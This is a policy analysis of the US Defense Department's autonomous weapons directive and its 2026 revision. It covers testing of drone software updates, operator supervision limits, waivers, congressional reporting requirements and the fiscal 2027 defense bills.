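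Updates must be tested even when they need no new approval. After a weapon's initial operational tests, its developers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. They must also identify any new "operating state", such as a search mode, and the Pentagon's testing director can order further tests of it. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The rule suits drones well, because even a small change, such as having a weapon switch from "link lost" to "search" instead of "return", may be dangerous.

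The rule is hard to follow when updates are frequent. A company can send new software to thousands of drones in a day, but an operational test against a realistic enemy takes far longer. Commanders who face a new kind of jamming will want the update before testing is finished.

### One operator, many drones

An operator's ability to step in before a supervised weapon does unacceptable damage depends partly on how many weapons that person is watching. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes. A new target then appears every six seconds on average. The operator can press the abort button in that time but can hardly judge whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor.

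A drone could count as supervised when one person watches two drones, but arguably not when that person watches 50. This can affect whether a weapon needs senior review, because several exemptions for defensive weapons require supervision. For weapons that go to review, the officials must verify before fielding that the controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. They could insist on a demonstration with as many drones per operator as the military plans to use, although the directive does not require this.

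### How much testing is enough

Fielding weapons in large numbers also changes what a good test record means. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any Replicator weapon. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend. If the trials are independent, the chance of no such failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible, which is about 3/*n*.

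With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. That would be an impressive record for a weapon that the military fires a few dozen times. If the military uses it in 4,000 engagements and the true rate is at the bound, about four attacks will hit the wrong target on average, and the chance of at least one is 98 percent. The true rate could be much lower, but the trials alone are not enough to establish that.

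Gathering the evidence is expensive too. Hicks put the cost of each Replicator system at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If every trial used up a $100,000 munition, 3,000 trials would cost $300 million, compared with about $1 billion for the whole first phase of Replicator over two years. Developers can save money by calling off attacks just before impact or using simulations, but a simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

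The assumption of independent trials is the weakest part of the calculation, because the drones all run the same software. A flaw might appear only under a rare combination of light and terrain, on one mission in a thousand, and make every drone on that mission attack the wrong vehicles. Over 20 missions of 200 drones each, the average would still be four failures, but there would be a 98 percent chance of no failures and a 2 percent chance that all 200 drones fail on at least one mission.

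Such a flaw is also harder to find. If the 3,000 clean trials consisted of 200 drones in each of 15 settings, they amount to only 15 independent tests for it, and the upper bound on how often a setting triggers the flaw is about 18 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Testers would learn more by using more settings and flying fewer drones in each.

### Can one review serve thousands of weapons?

Defenders of the existing process can reply that officials approve a design rather than each unit, so one review could cover ten thousand identical drones and most of their updates. A large fleet also produces more data from actual use, and developers can correct a fault in every drone at once.

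Mass production should not overwhelm the reviewers, because their workload depends on how many designs there are and how often those designs change substantially. Reviewing designs does less to address risk, which grows with the number of weapons in use and with how many share a flaw. A change in the number of weapons, or in the number of drones that one person controls, does not by itself require a new review. A design approved for use in groups of ten could later fly in groups of a thousand without one, if its algorithms and missions stayed within the original approval. The officials could prevent this by including a maximum group size in the approval.

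## How the policy can be waived, checked and rewritten

A limit on group size would bind the military only if the approval process applied. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that process for a particular weapon, and the department can rewrite it for every weapon it covers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite.

### The update due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. A search on December 6, 2026 found no revised directive and no report of one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. Outsiders cannot enforce the deadline in court, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government.

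The memorandum sets few requirements for the content of the update, which must take account of rapid progress in AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy on AI. The memorandum does not mention the directive's definitions, exemptions, senior review or waiver. After the update, the department must review the directive every year.

Yearly review would be a large change for a policy whose first two full versions were more than ten years apart. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave a reason for frequent revision in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a new policy may be out of date within six months. But with yearly changes, a weapon that takes three years to develop could face three sets of rules.

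Two parts of the general AI policy can conflict when applied to weapons. One directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to move quickly could easily count a two-stage senior review as one of these. The other requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed.

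If the department applied that definition to every weapon in flight, the new directive would be stricter than the 2023 text, which allows some weapons that nobody can recall after launch. On a looser reading, correcting the software between missions would be enough. Hegseth could therefore cite the memorandum to support either a stricter directive or a weaker one. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central standard in both earlier texts.

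It also promised a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days. The annex could contain some of the rules for AI in weapons, in which case even a published directive would not include all of them.

### The waiver

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four officials who sign the approvals may request a waiver: the under secretaries for policy, for acquisition and sustainment, and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. An armed service or a commander in the field has to persuade one of them to make the request. The deputy secretary may waive the review before development, the one before fielding, or both, as Breaking Defense noted when the text came out.

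The directive does not define "urgent military need". The term would easily cover a war in which enemy jamming has disabled the drones troops rely on and a munition that can search for targets by itself is ready to ship. A peacetime push to field thousands of drones before a possible war with China, which was roughly the reasoning behind Replicator, is a harder case, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

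The 2023 text also sets no expiry date for a waiver, does not limit how many weapons it may cover, and does not require the officials to carry out the waived review once the emergency has passed. A waiver for a cheap munition could therefore outlast the emergency that justified it and cover thousands of weapons.

The rest of the directive still applies to a weapon whose senior review is waived, including the rules on human judgment, testing and legal review. The main exception is the check on risks to non-targets, which appears only among the criteria for senior review, although the legal review would cover some of the same risks. The loss of independent review matters more, because the service that wants the weapon then makes most of the judgments about whether the weapon meets the rules.

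Some kind of waiver is hard to avoid, because troops under attack can't wait while officials study a design, and commanders might ignore a rule that made no allowance for this. These reasons support a temporary waiver followed by a proper review, but the 2023 text does not limit waivers in that way.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

There is little public information about the reviews. According to Gregory Allen in 2022, no part of the department had yet tried to get a weapon through the review process. Officials said nothing as specific about the 2023 text in the months after its release. A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters in September 2023 that the department was always evaluating which reviews its potential systems needed, but could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*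 (2023) adds that Michael Horowitz had said something similar that summer.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Officials had said only that the country might be compelled to develop them if its competitors did.

The department has a good reason to keep quiet about individual weapons. An enemy who learns that a drone can choose targets without a radio link also learns that jamming the link won't stop it. This reason hardly applies to totals. Each year, the department could publish how many weapons it reviewed, approved and refused, and how many reviews it waived, without naming any of the weapons.

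### The Human Rights Watch and Harvard review

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published their review of the directive in February 2023, a few weeks after the new text took effect. They objected to some of its wording, such as the preference for "judgment" over "control". They also doubted how much the policy could restrain anyone, however well it was worded, because the deputy secretary can waive the review, the process lacks transparency, and the policy does not cover the CIA. They also objected that it is only a policy, and wanted binding rules in US law and an international treaty.

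Even after the 2026 memorandum, a CIA drone that picked its own targets would not need approval from the three senior officials. The memorandum's general AI policy covers the intelligence agencies, so AI that the CIA adopts has to be reliable and controllable. But the memorandum orders only the Pentagon to update a weapons directive.

Defenders of the directive can reply that a demanding review influences programs before anyone submits a weapon. A program manager who has to convince three of the Pentagon's most senior officials will drop a weak proposal or give an operator the final say over targets. Allen interpreted the lack of submissions in much the same way.

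The reply is plausible, but the secrecy makes it nearly impossible to test. The waiver also weakens the deterrent, because a manager who expects one has less reason to worry about the review.

The objection that the directive is only a policy is stronger, and the events of 2026 support it. A deputy secretary approved the 2012 and 2023 texts, and a president ordered a replacement in one sentence. Changing a statute would take a vote of Congress. A statute could also cover the CIA.

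A treaty is much less likely. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the US government does not support one. The UN talks on these weapons, which began in 2014, work by consensus, so the United States or any other major military power can block an agreement.

US officials also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In a 2018 paper quoted by the research service, the government wrote that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk of collateral damage. This is a fair objection to banning every such weapon, but not to a treaty that permits the accurate ones and sets conditions for their use. Governments at the talks have proposed regulation as well as bans.

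### What Congress has required

Congress lets the Pentagon decide what the directive says, but three annual defense acts, listed in the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer, have each added a requirement to report on it.

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
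| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive | Within 30 days, according to the bill text |

The waiver rule is the most detailed. Under the bill text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the notice must include the department's reason for granting the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The duration estimate partly makes up for the directive's lack of an expiry date for waivers. The requirement also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not avoid it by renumbering the policy.

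The department could avoid reporting waivers by issuing a new directive that exempted more weapons from senior review, because those weapons would need no waiver. Congress would then have to rely on the yearly reports and on the 2024 rule, which requires an explanation of the change to the directive.

The notices go to the defense committees, and the public may never see them. If Hegseth issued an update in September without publishing it, the committees should have heard about it by the end of October.

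The waiver notice also comes after the decision. A commander could receive a thousand munitions under a waiver and use all of them before the 30 days were up. Congress could still stop further purchases or hold hearings, but it has no veto. The yearly reports take even longer, although the committees should eventually learn from them which weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

### The arguments of 2026

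A contract dispute brought the directive to wider attention before Trump ordered the rewrite. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). Without limits in the contract, the government's own rules mattered more, and the main rule on autonomous weapons was the directive, which permits them.

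The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this rule as widely seen as a response to the Anthropic case. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This second rule has a safety benefit for weapons, because a drone maker could not secretly release software that changes how its drones choose targets.

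Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the dangers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described Pentagon staff as hurrying to meet the deadline.

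The letter's most original argument is about foreign bases. The United States depends on allies for airfields, ports and permission to fly over their territory, and a host government might withdraw that access if an American drone killed its civilians or soldiers. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego offered no evidence that anyone was planning this, but asked whether the department had assessed the possibility. The method is realistic, since the 2023 text lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's failure.

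He also asked whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over the first phase of Replicator, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His question on friendly fire covered software that only recommends targets. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so even a strong update could leave that software out.

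Gallego wanted answers by June 26. When NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter, he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in a statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop. Officers had made the same mistake in 2021, but it was more serious in 2026, when the department was rewriting the policy and senators were trying to find out what it would keep.

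Horowitz was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the text he worked on was meant to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong incentive to want weapons that hit enemy tanks and don't attack their own troops. They have less incentive to prevent rare errors that harm only foreign civilians, because those errors are harder to notice and have fewer consequences for the unit, so independent testing matters most for them.

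In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing director, who is responsible for independent testing, to cut the office's staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Under the 2023 directive, the office oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programs and can order further tests after a software change. The services carry out the tests themselves, so the cuts won't necessarily reduce the number of tests. But they leave fewer people outside the services to notice when a test is too easy, while the number of autonomous systems and software updates is growing.

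### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Both chambers of Congress responded through the annual defense bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. According to NOTUS, the committee's version would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

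The incident reports could be the most useful part. The Pentagon must already tell Congress what it has approved, deployed or waived, but no existing duty specifically covers what went wrong afterward. With incident reports, the committees could compare failures in the field with the test results the Pentagon had relied on.

The Senate bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The military could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's central phrase from the design of weapons to the planning of attacks, where software increasingly finds the targets. It would also give the phrase the force of law, but the bill doesn't define what that judgment would involve.

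Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz suggested that Congress pass a law making people central to decisions about the use of force. Such a law would still have to settle whether one decision may cover a whole group of drones.

The House Armed Services Committee's bill tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This would let the Pentagon adjust the details as technology changes. But the bill would add little to what the president had already ordered, and a later secretary could undo the details as easily as the department wrote them.

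Both bills have met opposition for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's bill the week before for the same reason. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

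By September 18, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO, 2026). The Senate had failed to bring its bill to the floor, by 50 votes to 46, so its negotiators might have to work from the committee's version, which the full chamber had never debated. A search in early December found no final bill. The negotiators can keep the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, replace them with the House's looser instruction, or drop both.
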